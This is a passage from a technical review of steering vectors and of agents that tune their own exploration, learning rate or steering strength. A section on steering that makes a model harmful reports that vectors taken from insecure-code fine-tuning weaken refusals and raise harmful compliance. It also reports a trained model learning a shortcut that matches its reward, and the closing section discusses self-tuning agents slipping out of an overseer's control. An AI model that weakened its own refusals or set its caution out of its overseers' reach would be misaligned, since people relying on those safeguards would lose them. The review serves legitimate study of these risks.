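A steering vector can have the right effect on average and still fail on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* by steering two models on 40 datasets, nearly all of them about a model's personality or behaviour. For each question, they subtracted the other answer's logit from the desired answer's logit at seven steering strengths, then fitted a line to the differences. For example, if strengths of −1, 0 and 1 give differences of −2,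 0.5 and 2, the slope is 2. A negative slope means that the vector steers the model away from the desired answer.

On several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes, meaning the vector worked backwards on them. An average can hide this. For example, slopes of 3, 2 and −1 have a positive average of about 1.3. On the dataset closest to patience, which is about preferring immediate rewards, the slopes formed two clusters rather than one.

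The answer format caused part of the problem. Tan and colleagues had balanced their examples so that the desired answer was "A" as often as "B", but the vectors still worked better for one letter than the other, and which letter it was varied between datasets. A patience vector that works better for "B" could therefore seem to work well in a test where the patient answer is usually "B".

Braun and colleagues' vectors pushed about a third of inputs across 36 datasets the wrong way, but the team found two signs that a vector will be reliable. One is that the differences between the example answers point in similar directions. In the toy example about patience, the three differences between patient and impatient answers have cosines of 0.87 to 0.89 with their average. Differences of (6, 0), (0, 6) and (−3, −3) average to (1, 1), but the third points in exactly the opposite direction to that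 average. A vector built from examples like these is likely to push some inputs the wrong way.

The other sign is that the activations for the two kinds of answer form separate groups along the vector. Braun and colleagues measured this with d′, the gap between the groups relative to their spread. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that a larger activation difference did not predict better steering across 50 behaviours. This does not necessarily contradict Braun and colleagues, because separation depends on the spread as well as the gap. Groups whose averages are 10 apart overlap heavily if each has a standard deviation of 10, while groups only 2 apart barely overlap if the standard deviation is 0.5.

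Poorly chosen examples can also make a vector represent their topic along with the intended disposition. If most examples of patience concern retirement savings, the vector may represent savings as well as patience. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) deliberately created this problem by taking about 90% of its examples from one topic. The ordinary vector then pointed mostly towards the topic (cosine 0.85), and its steering score fell by 46%.

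The paper's own method keeps only the directions in which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts. With this method, the cosine with the topic was 0.07, and the score fell by only 12%.

### New prompts, languages and conversations

Tan and colleagues also built vectors with an ordinary prompt and applied them when another prompt encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer in the original setting usually remained so, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but steering was weaker on average in the new settings. Steering tended to transfer better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because operators most need steering when a model would otherwise behave differently.

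In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer across languages. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models. They chose each method's strength using English prompts, then switched to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the target concept, how relevant it was to the request, and how fluent it was. The table gives some of the smaller model's results, with English first and the average of the other languages second.

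| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 100% |
| Trained vector with varying strength (A-PSR) | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 92% |
| Difference between means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 46% |
| Trained network that steers from a description (FLAS) | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 | 43% |

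The third row is the simple method from the toy example. Its effect on the target concept carried over almost perfectly, but the damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled. As a result, less than half of the benefit remained in the overall score, which combines all three measures. A researcher who measured only the target concept would have reported complete transfer. These concepts were mostly topics and kinds of text, so dispositions may behave differently.

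Steering is also harder to maintain in long conversations. Over 20 turns, Xenos and colleagues' method kept a combined score for concept and fluency of 80% and eventually matched a system prompt, while other steering methods drifted. Training on longer contexts can also help. In *DIAL* (2026), the trained steering method scored 0.65 lower on turns 2 to 10 of a conversation than on the same requests asked separately, and its score was 0.75 by turn 10. A version trained on longer contexts stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

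Transfer between tasks varies widely. Risk vectors kept only 7% of their effect when transferred between two gambling tasks, while a patience vector derived from planning questions strongly changed advice about money. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested steering vectors meant to make models acknowledge hints that had influenced their answers. Vectors from any of its datasets worked on a set of difficult science questions. The effect across datasets was largest in Gemma 3 12B, and steering had no effect in Qwen 3.5 9B.

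*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that a direction for calling tools kept working with new tasks, interfaces and request wordings. In some of these tests, the researchers first adjusted the direction's strength using examples from the new domain, so the original strength might not have carried over.

The required strength also changed between chat and agent loops for most of the models Pinto tested. The fitted curves levelled off at nearly the same height in both settings, but Pinto draws no conclusion from this about how much steering can achieve in each. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect in the agent loop ranged from 7% to 111% of the effect in chat, depending on the strength.

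Engineers cannot yet calculate in advance how much to adjust the steering strength when moving from chat to an agent. Before testing Gemma 3 12B, Pinto predicted that the model would need stronger steering in the agent than in chat, but it needed less. Pinto also ruled out the simplest explanation for the difference, that agent prompts change the typical size of the activations. The activations were smaller in the agent loop in all five cases measured, but the required strength rose in one model and fell in others.

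### Steering that makes a model harmful

Off-target effects can extend to safety. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) showed that a steering vector can have a similar effect without changing the model's weights.

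The researchers fine-tuned a copy of each model on insecure code. Then they gave the copy and the original the same 6,000 programming requests and recorded the activations of both. The steering vector was the average difference between the two sets of activations. They added three times this vector to the original model's activations while it read a prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer.

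Finally, they gave the models harmful requests from two safety tests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model rated both harmful and coherent.

| Model | StrongREJECT, original | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% | 39.7% |
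| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% | 34.0% |

The original models gave such answers to fewer than 5% of the HEx-PHI requests. In Gemma and Llama, fine-tuning did not raise the rate on StrongREJECT, but the vector derived from it did. The vector's strength may explain this, since the vector exaggerates the change that fine-tuning made.

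In Qwen3.5 27B, the rate rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37.4% at strength 2.5, then fell to zero at strength 5. Only 4 of the model's 313 answers at strength 5 were coherent enough to count, so the zero does not mean the model had become safe again. Cao and colleagues report a rate of 12.8% at strength 3 in this test but 23.3% in their main comparison, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The term "emergent misalignment" may also be too broad for these results. It originally described models that gave harmful answers to ordinary open-ended questions, while these tests measure whether a model helps with overtly harmful requests. A vector could weaken refusals without giving the model bad aims.

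Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code did not cause comparable increases. But vectors from three other kinds of bad advice also raised the rate in Qwen3.5 27B, including risky financial advice. An engineer who wanted a bolder investment agent might use such advice, and would then need to check that the agent still refuses harmful requests.

Ordinary steering can have side effects on safety too. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tested five methods on three model families and found that some social behaviours worsened by up to 76%. Steering meant to affect hallucination also shifted political views, and the shifts differed between models.

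### What a convincing demonstration needs

A team that believes it has a vector for patience should first compare it with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. Cao and colleagues cite work in which even random vectors weakened refusals, so an effect above zero is weak evidence that the vector controls patience specifically. Using more random vectors makes a chance win less likely. A patience vector that was no better than random would beat all five random vectors one time in six, but all 19 only one time in 20.

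The team also needs measures of behaviour that patience should not affect, such as gambles that pay out immediately, exploration in a bandit task, questions to the user and refusals of harmful requests. These should come from separate tests, because measures calculated from the same record can change together, as Yap's did. Yap divides a vector's effect on the trait it targets by its largest effect on any other trait. None of the five vectors scored above 1, but the autonomy and deference vectors could not have done so, because any change in one of their measures comes with an equal and opposite change in the other.

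Testing one signal strength is not enough. Pinto fitted a curve only when the tests in both chat and the agent loop used at least five strengths, covered a fourfold range, and included the strength that produced half the maximum effect. The team should also report coherence at each strength, so that readers can tell whether the model has become patient or incoherent.

To test transfer, the team should choose the layer and strength on one set of tasks and keep them fixed for the new tests. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) likewise tests a method at one fixed setting instead of adjusting it for each scenario. If the vector came from questions about money, the new tests could include a long, tedious task, another language, and the twentieth turn of a conversation.

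Finally, the agent has to remain good at its work, and changing its personality can affect that. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found that task performance differed by about 12% between high and low openness, compared with 4% for neuroticism. The team should measure task success separately from patience and count the runs in which the agent did nothing.

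A study of a control signal for patience should run the same tests on a written instruction to be patient. Yang and colleagues found no activation steering method that had a stronger effect than their best prompt without also causing more side effects.

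## Can an agent learn to adjust these settings itself?

An agent can learn to adjust its own exploration, learning rate or steering strength, and this often improves its performance somewhat. The agent then depends on the measure of success that guides the adjustment, and some methods leave no separate setting for a person to read or change.

The case for automatic adjustment is that no single value suits every situation. Engineers often lower the learning rate as training goes on. OIST points out that a rate of 1/t at step t gives every past outcome equal weight, which works well if the world never changes. Suppose pressing a button gives no reward for 1,000 steps and then gives a reward of 1 every time. Ten steps after the change, an agent with a rate of 1/t estimates the button's value at about 0.01, while one with a fixed rate of 0.1 estimates it at 0.65.

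The right amount of patience also depends on how long the agent expects to last. *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer and Doya, 2003) notes that discounting by γ is equivalent to not discounting but having a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. A γ of 0.99 therefore suits an agent that expects to last another 100 steps. A robot that must recharge before its battery runs out has less reason to care about rewards beyond that point.

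### Trying a change and keeping it if it helps

Schweighofer and Doya wanted one simple rule that could tune the learning rate, the inverse temperature and the discount factor. They borrowed the idea from a type of artificial neuron that adds a little noise to its output and shifts towards whatever noise increased the reward. Their algorithm does the same to the settings:

1. The program adds a small random amount to the base value of a metaparameter. For example, it might raise an inverse temperature of 2 to 2.3.
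2. The agent acts and learns with the changed value for a while.
3. The program tracks two running averages of the reward, one over a short period and one over a longer period.
4. If the short-run average is higher, the program moves the base value towards the changed value. If it is lower, the program moves the base value the other way.
5. The program draws a new random amount and repeats the process.

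The change in the base value is

μ × (short-run average − long-run average) × random amount

where μ sets the size of the steps. With μ = 0.5 and averages of 1.2 and 1.0, the base value in the example rises from 2 to 2.03. If the short-run average were 0.8, it would fall to 1.97. Good luck will sometimes reward a bad change, but it is as likely to coincide with an increase as with a decrease, so its effects tend to cancel out.

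The program has to evaluate γ by the rewards the agent actually receives, because a higher γ raises the agent's predicted values even if its behaviour stays the same. Similarly, *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition* (2017) trains agents to maximise discounted reward but selects which ones continue using a separate measure based on the task's overall goal.

Schweighofer and Doya tested their algorithm on a movement-control problem and a simulated game with four pictures and two buttons. In the game, each press determined both the immediate reward and the next picture, so an agent had to look beyond the next reward. The algorithm found suitable settings in both tasks and kept adjusting them when conditions changed. Schweighofer and Doya suggest that the brief and background components of dopamine activity could also carry the signal the algorithm uses.

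The rule works without a theory of what each setting does, but it adds five parameters, two shared and three specific to each metaparameter. Schweighofer and Doya ask whether another algorithm must tune these. Timing is also a problem when the rule adjusts patience (γ), because a trained agent may not act more patiently until it has relearned its values. If the program evaluates a change in γ before then, it can't measure the effect.

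A recent version in *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Adaptation as a Mechanism for Learning in Brains and Machines* (2024) tunes the amount of random variation in a learning system. The amount drifts randomly around an average, and the average moves towards the current amount when rewards are better than expected. When the correct answer to a simple task flipped from +1 to −1, this system found the new answer faster than one with a fixed amount of variation. *Active exploration in parameterized reinforcement learning* (2016) also uses two running averages of reward. It adjusts two exploration settings after every step: one controls which action the agent picks, and the other controls how much the agent varies the details of that action.

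### A network that adapts with frozen weights

Meta-reinforcement learning works without adjusting any named setting. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a long series of two-armed bandits. The network carried activity forward from one step to the next, and at each step it received its last action and reward. The arms' reward rates changed with each episode, so the network could not succeed by always favouring the same arm.

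The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new bandits. On each one, it tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard bandit algorithms. Since the weights could not change, the network must have used its activity to keep track of what it had learned. Ordinary reinforcement learning had produced a second, faster learning process inside the network.

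That process depended on the training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained another network on bandits in which the two arms' reward probabilities always added up to 1, so evidence that the left arm gives a reward 80% of the time is also evidence that the right arm gives one 20% of the time. This network found the better arm sooner on problems with that structure.

The researchers then tested whether a frozen network would learn faster in a changing environment. The task alternated between stable periods, when reward rates held steady, and volatile periods, when they changed. The network had no explicit learning rate, but its effective learning rate is how far each result shifts its behaviour.

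The network's effective learning rate was higher in the volatile periods, as it was for people in an earlier experiment with the same task. The pattern appeared across eight separately trained networks, and about 37% of the network's units tracked how volatile the task was. These effective rates were also orders of magnitude above 0.00005, the rate the researchers used to train the weights, so the network was not simply reusing that rate.

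This is good evidence that an agent can adapt how it learns without a dedicated signal for the learning rate. It weakens one argument for Doya's mapping, because a brain might show the same flexibility without acetylcholine setting its learning rate. But Wang and colleagues trained the network on episodes with varying volatility, so the result does not show that the network could handle a kind of change that was absent from its training.

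This network has no setting that an engineer could lower to make it learn more slowly. Changing the units that track volatility might work, but in language models, activations that let engineers detect a disposition accurately with a classifier have often been poor places to change it, and the same could be true here.

### A version with visible signals

*The reinforcement metalearner as a biologically plausible meta-learning framework* (Vriens, Horan and colleagues, 2024) argues against using such networks as models of the brain. The networks can have billions of free parameters, and their internal computations do not correspond to recognisable processes such as attention or memory. A network flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour also makes few predictions that an experiment could prove wrong.

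The reinforcement meta-learner is a model with separate parts that have assigned jobs. One part, representing a region at the front of the brain, monitors the rate of reward. If the rate falls, this part can increase dopamine and noradrenaline, which improve the performance of the modules doing the task. Each boost carries a penalty, and the model learns when the gain in reward outweighs it. If the penalty is 0.1 and a boost raises the average reward from 0.6 to 0.8, the model should use it. If the task is easy and the reward would rise only from 0.95 to 0.97, it should not.

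Vriens and colleagues, including Massimo Silvetti, who helped develop the model, report that it reproduces findings on memory, physical effort, curiosity and faster learning in volatile environments. Reproducing known findings is weaker evidence than predicting new ones, but the model predicts which signal should rise and when, so researchers can check it against recordings.

They accept the less constrained approach for engineering and give a self-driving car as an example. But their complaint about interpretation matters there too. Someone responsible for the car would want to know whether it had just become less cautious, and a separate signal would make that easier to see.

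### Disagreement as a reason to explore

In *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024) built an agent whose settings depend on its uncertainty. They combined Doya's proposal that noradrenaline controls the randomness of choice with Dayan and Yu's proposal that it signals unexpected uncertainty. Because an artificial agent has no noradrenaline, they needed a substitute it could measure.

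They used an ensemble, a group of learners that each estimate the value of every arm. If the learners disagree, the agent doesn't yet know enough. If they agree but the rewards still vary, the arm itself is unpredictable, and more experience will not remove the variation. Lee and colleagues call the first quantity E and the second A, and set

temperature = average E over the arms

learning rate = E / (E + A)

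Suppose the world has just changed, with E = 4 and A = 1 for every arm. The learning rate is then 0.8 and the temperature is 4, so an agent choosing between two arms valued at 3 and 2 picks the better one only 56% of the time. Once the learners largely agree and E falls to 0.1, the temperature is 0.1 and the learning rate about 0.09, so the agent almost always picks the better arm and a single unusual reward barely changes its estimate.

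In this scheme, more noradrenaline makes choices more random, the reverse of Doya's original mapping. Lee and colleagues justify the change by linking temperature, which sets this randomness, to the background level of noradrenaline, whereas Doya's argument relied on brief bursts. The agent can adjust its exploration and learning rate but not its patience (the discount factor), which they left out because they found too little agreement about what serotonin signals.

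The agent was tested on a five-armed bandit whose rewards had a 40% chance of changing completely every 500 steps. Over 210 runs, the temperature and learning rate jumped after each change and then fell. In a new situation, the agent initially lost more reward than the comparison methods because it was exploring, but it did better later and had lower total regret. Versions that received the true uncertainties did better still, so better estimates of uncertainty should improve the agent.

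With this temperature formula, how randomly an agent chooses depends on the units of reward. E is a variance, so multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies E by 100 but the gaps between arms by only 10, and the same agent would choose more randomly. An agent that has settled on one arm could also miss an improvement in another, since nothing it observes would make its learners disagree. The test was unlikely to expose this second problem because all the arms changed together.

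### Stress, curiosity and confidence

A more speculative proposal sets several learning parameters from signals named after emotions. In Tiwari (2025), *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, the signals work as follows:

- **Stress** is a running average of bad surprises, and it can raise the learning rate to as much as six times its base value.
- **Curiosity** is a running average of how badly the agent predicts what will happen next. When it is low, the agent gets a larger bonus for acting unpredictably.
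- **Confidence** is high when the agent's value estimates are steady, and it limits how far one update can change the policy.

Tiwari tested the system on balancing a pole on a moving cart. After 500 episodes, gravity rose from 9.8 to 30 and the pole's mass doubled. The agent with the three signals recovered within about 50 episodes, while an ordinary agent did not. A version without the stress signal also failed to recover.

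The comparison was uneven because, by the time gravity changed, the ordinary agent's learning rate had decayed to 0.00001, while stress raised the new agent's rate to about 0.0018, roughly 180 times as high. An ordinary agent with a constant learning rate might also have recovered. Stress stayed high even after the new agent had recovered, at a level where the formula keeps the learning rate near its maximum, so the signal did little to track current conditions in this test.

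In the other test, a maze with a single reward, the new agent succeeded 88.7% of the time and the best comparison agent 55.2%. These averages come from only five runs per method. Tiwari also planned a test in which the rewards for two keys would swap, but reports no results for it. The suggested uses in language models, such as raising the temperature when text becomes repetitive, are untested. All three signals in the experiments act through training, so they would have no effect on an agent with frozen weights.

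### A language model that picks its own temperature

A fixed temperature applies the same randomness to every token, although some tokens matter more than others. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that reads a language model's last layer before the model generates each token. The network first decides whether to change the temperature and, if so, picks a new value between 0.6 and 1.5.

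They trained this network and the language model together on maths problems. For each problem, the system wrote eight answers and compared each one's score with the group's average. It then made the words and temperature choices used in the better answers more likely. The two parts took turns to update, so that neither had to learn while the other was changing.

The table shows results for two small Qwen3 models. Accuracy is the average over six maths benchmarks. The last column shows how often at least one of eight attempts was right, averaged over three of those benchmarks.

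| Temperature | Accuracy, 1.7B model | Accuracy, 4B model | Solved in eight tries, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 29.4% | 39.6% | 68.4% |
| Falling from 1.2 to 0.1 | 29.4% | 39.7% | 68.8% |
| Learned, one value per answer | 28.3% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Learned, changing within the answer | 30.5% | 40.9% | 73.5% |

Accuracy is only a little over one percentage point higher than with the best fixed temperature. The larger gain in the last column suggests that the main benefit is a wider range of approaches to each problem. Each method used its own temperatures during both training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from training on more varied answers.

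The system tended to raise the temperature for harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", where the reasoning could take a new direction. It lowered the temperature for calculations and final answers. Zhou and colleagues did not program this pattern, though a person might well choose it. The 4B model did worse when the network chose a new temperature at every token than when it chose one per prompt, so it was important that the network could leave the setting unchanged.

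The method also helped on science questions and programming tasks outside its training, though sometimes by very little. With the 4B model, it beat the next-best method on a set of graduate-level science questions by 0.07 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues warn against using it for open-ended or safety-critical work without a reliable way to check the answers, because more exploration can produce more wrong or unsafe intermediate steps.

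### Better scores from greedier agents

Training can also teach a language model to explore through its written reasoning, without changing the temperature. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits. Before each choice, the prompt listed how often the model had tried each arm and that arm's average reward. Like the recurrent network, the trained model had to adapt to each new bandit with its weights frozen.

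The researchers compared four kinds of training. In one, the model copied worked examples of the UCB algorithm, which adds a bonus to arms it has tried less. The other three used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the bandit's own rewards, on how good the chosen arm really was, or on whether the model made the same choice as UCB. Training runs lasted 50 rounds and tests lasted 300.

The table gives results for the 7B model over 64 test runs. A greedy choice picks the arm with the best average so far. The last column counts runs in which the agent never chose the best arm after round 150.

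| Agent | Average reward | Best arm chosen | Greedy choices | Best arm abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0 of 64 |
| Copied UCB examples | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 4 of 64 |
| Rewarded with payments | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 3 of 64 |
| Rewarded for arm quality | 1.01 | 81% | 96% | 4 of 64 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 6 of 64 |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 3 of 64 |
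| Always greedy | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 16 of 64 |

Every kind of training raised the average reward and made the model greedier. The untrained model never abandoned the best arm for good, but it wasted many more rounds on worse ones. It is less clear whether the trained models are too greedy. UCB also abandoned the best arm in three runs, and the difference between three runs and six could easily be chance.

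Better evidence comes from the reasoning of the model that Chen and colleagues rewarded for matching UCB. UCB's bonus for an arm is proportional to

√(log t / N)

where t is the total number of rounds and N is how often the agent has tried that arm. The bonus for a neglected arm slowly grows, so UCB eventually tries it again. The model instead learned to use

√(log(N + 1) / N)

which stays the same until the agent tries the arm again. For an arm tried twice, with the multiplier of 0.5 that Chen and colleagues used, UCB's bonus rises from 0.70 at round 50 to 0.84 at round 300. The model's version stays at 0.37. Two unlucky rewards could therefore put it off a good arm permanently.

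Chen and colleagues suggest that the reward encouraged this. Late in a run, UCB nearly always makes the greedy choice, so a model can match UCB most of the time without learning when to explore. The shortcut may do little harm over 300 rounds, but it would be a serious fault in an agent that has to notice when a neglected option improves.

A model trained to copy worked examples, all with rewards of 0 or 1, made mistakes in simple calculations when given negative rewards, and then often ignored the values it had calculated. Models trained by reinforcement learning to match UCB handled unfamiliar rewards better.

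### Choosing a steering strength during a coding task

As with temperature, a steering strength that helps an agent investigate a bug may hold it back once it knows the cause. In *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) let a separate program choose the strength while a coding agent worked. They started from a steering method meant to stop agents from thinking too long or acting too hastily. One version limits how far the activations can move along two directions linked to those habits.

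A task can take more than 200 turns, where a turn is one response and tool call, and the program learns only at the end whether the agent succeeded. It therefore can't tell directly which turns had the right strength. Luan and colleagues deal with this in four steps:

1. Before each turn, the program calculates where each candidate setting would leave the activations. It gives a higher score, or hint, to settings that would keep them in the normal range.
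2. It picks a setting at random, favouring those with good hints and good past results.
3. It reuses the same random numbers throughout the task, which makes it more likely to stay with one setting.
4. If it used one setting for the whole task, it compares the result with what the hints predicted and corrects its score for that setting.

They tested this with Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of programming tasks. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed using the capping version.

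| Method | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | Terminal Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.0% | 28.1% |
| Fixed cap | 62.0% | 32.6% |
| Cap chosen once per task, from past results | 62.0% | 31.5% |
| Cap chosen every turn, from hints and past results | 65.0% | 34.8% |

Most of the improvement over no steering came from the fixed cap. Choosing a cap at every turn instead added 15 completed tasks on the first benchmark and two on the second. Adaptive choice also raised the scores of the other version of the steering method, from 57% to 63% on the first benchmark and from 30.3% to 32.6% on the second. It is encouraging that all four results improved, but a difference of two tasks means little on its own.

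It is also unclear how much the program learned from past results. In simulations, it needed about 50,000 turns to overtake a simpler method that learned only from task results. Terminal Bench has 89 tasks with a limit of 128 turns each, or at most about 11,400 turns. If the advantage there is real, it probably comes mainly from the hints. A version that used only the hints would test this.

Luan and colleagues also tested five strengths on four tasks to show that no fixed strength suits every task. The agent solved at most two tasks at any one strength, but counting only the best strength for each task, chosen afterwards, raises the total to three. This is weak evidence, because an agent can fail a task once and solve it on the next attempt with the same settings. Choosing the best of five attempts would improve the score even if the strength made no difference.

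### What an overseer gives up

An agent that adjusts its own settings can fit them to its situation more closely than a person who chooses them in advance, but its caution and exploration at a given moment then depend on its measure of success rather than on the overseer's decision. Suppose the household robot tunes its own caution using Schweighofer and Doya's rule. Being bolder adds 0.01 to its reward per step, but also adds a 1 in 5,000 chance per step of a collision that subtracts 100. Boldness therefore lowers the average reward, because the expected loss from collisions is 0.02 per step, twice the gain. Yet about 82% of trials lasting 1,000 steps would contain no extra collision, so boldness would usually look like an improvement, and the rule would correct the mistake only after the robot had hit something.

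An agent that changes its own caution is also harder to test than one whose caution is fixed at a single value. The team has to test it at every value it might choose, including low caution near a child, and also test how it chooses. That choice was easier to test with the hazard-triggered switch in the maze game, because its designers wrote the rule and could see the control signal change.

Some self-adjusting systems let an overseer limit the settings an agent can choose. Zhou and colleagues keep the temperature between 0.6 and 1.5, and Luan and colleagues' program can choose only from a list of eight settings. The recurrent network and the bandit-trained language models have no comparable setting to restrict. For a disposition that matters to safety, such as caution, an engineer could keep a separate signal with a minimum that the agent cannot change, and let the agent adjust the signal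 only above that minimum.
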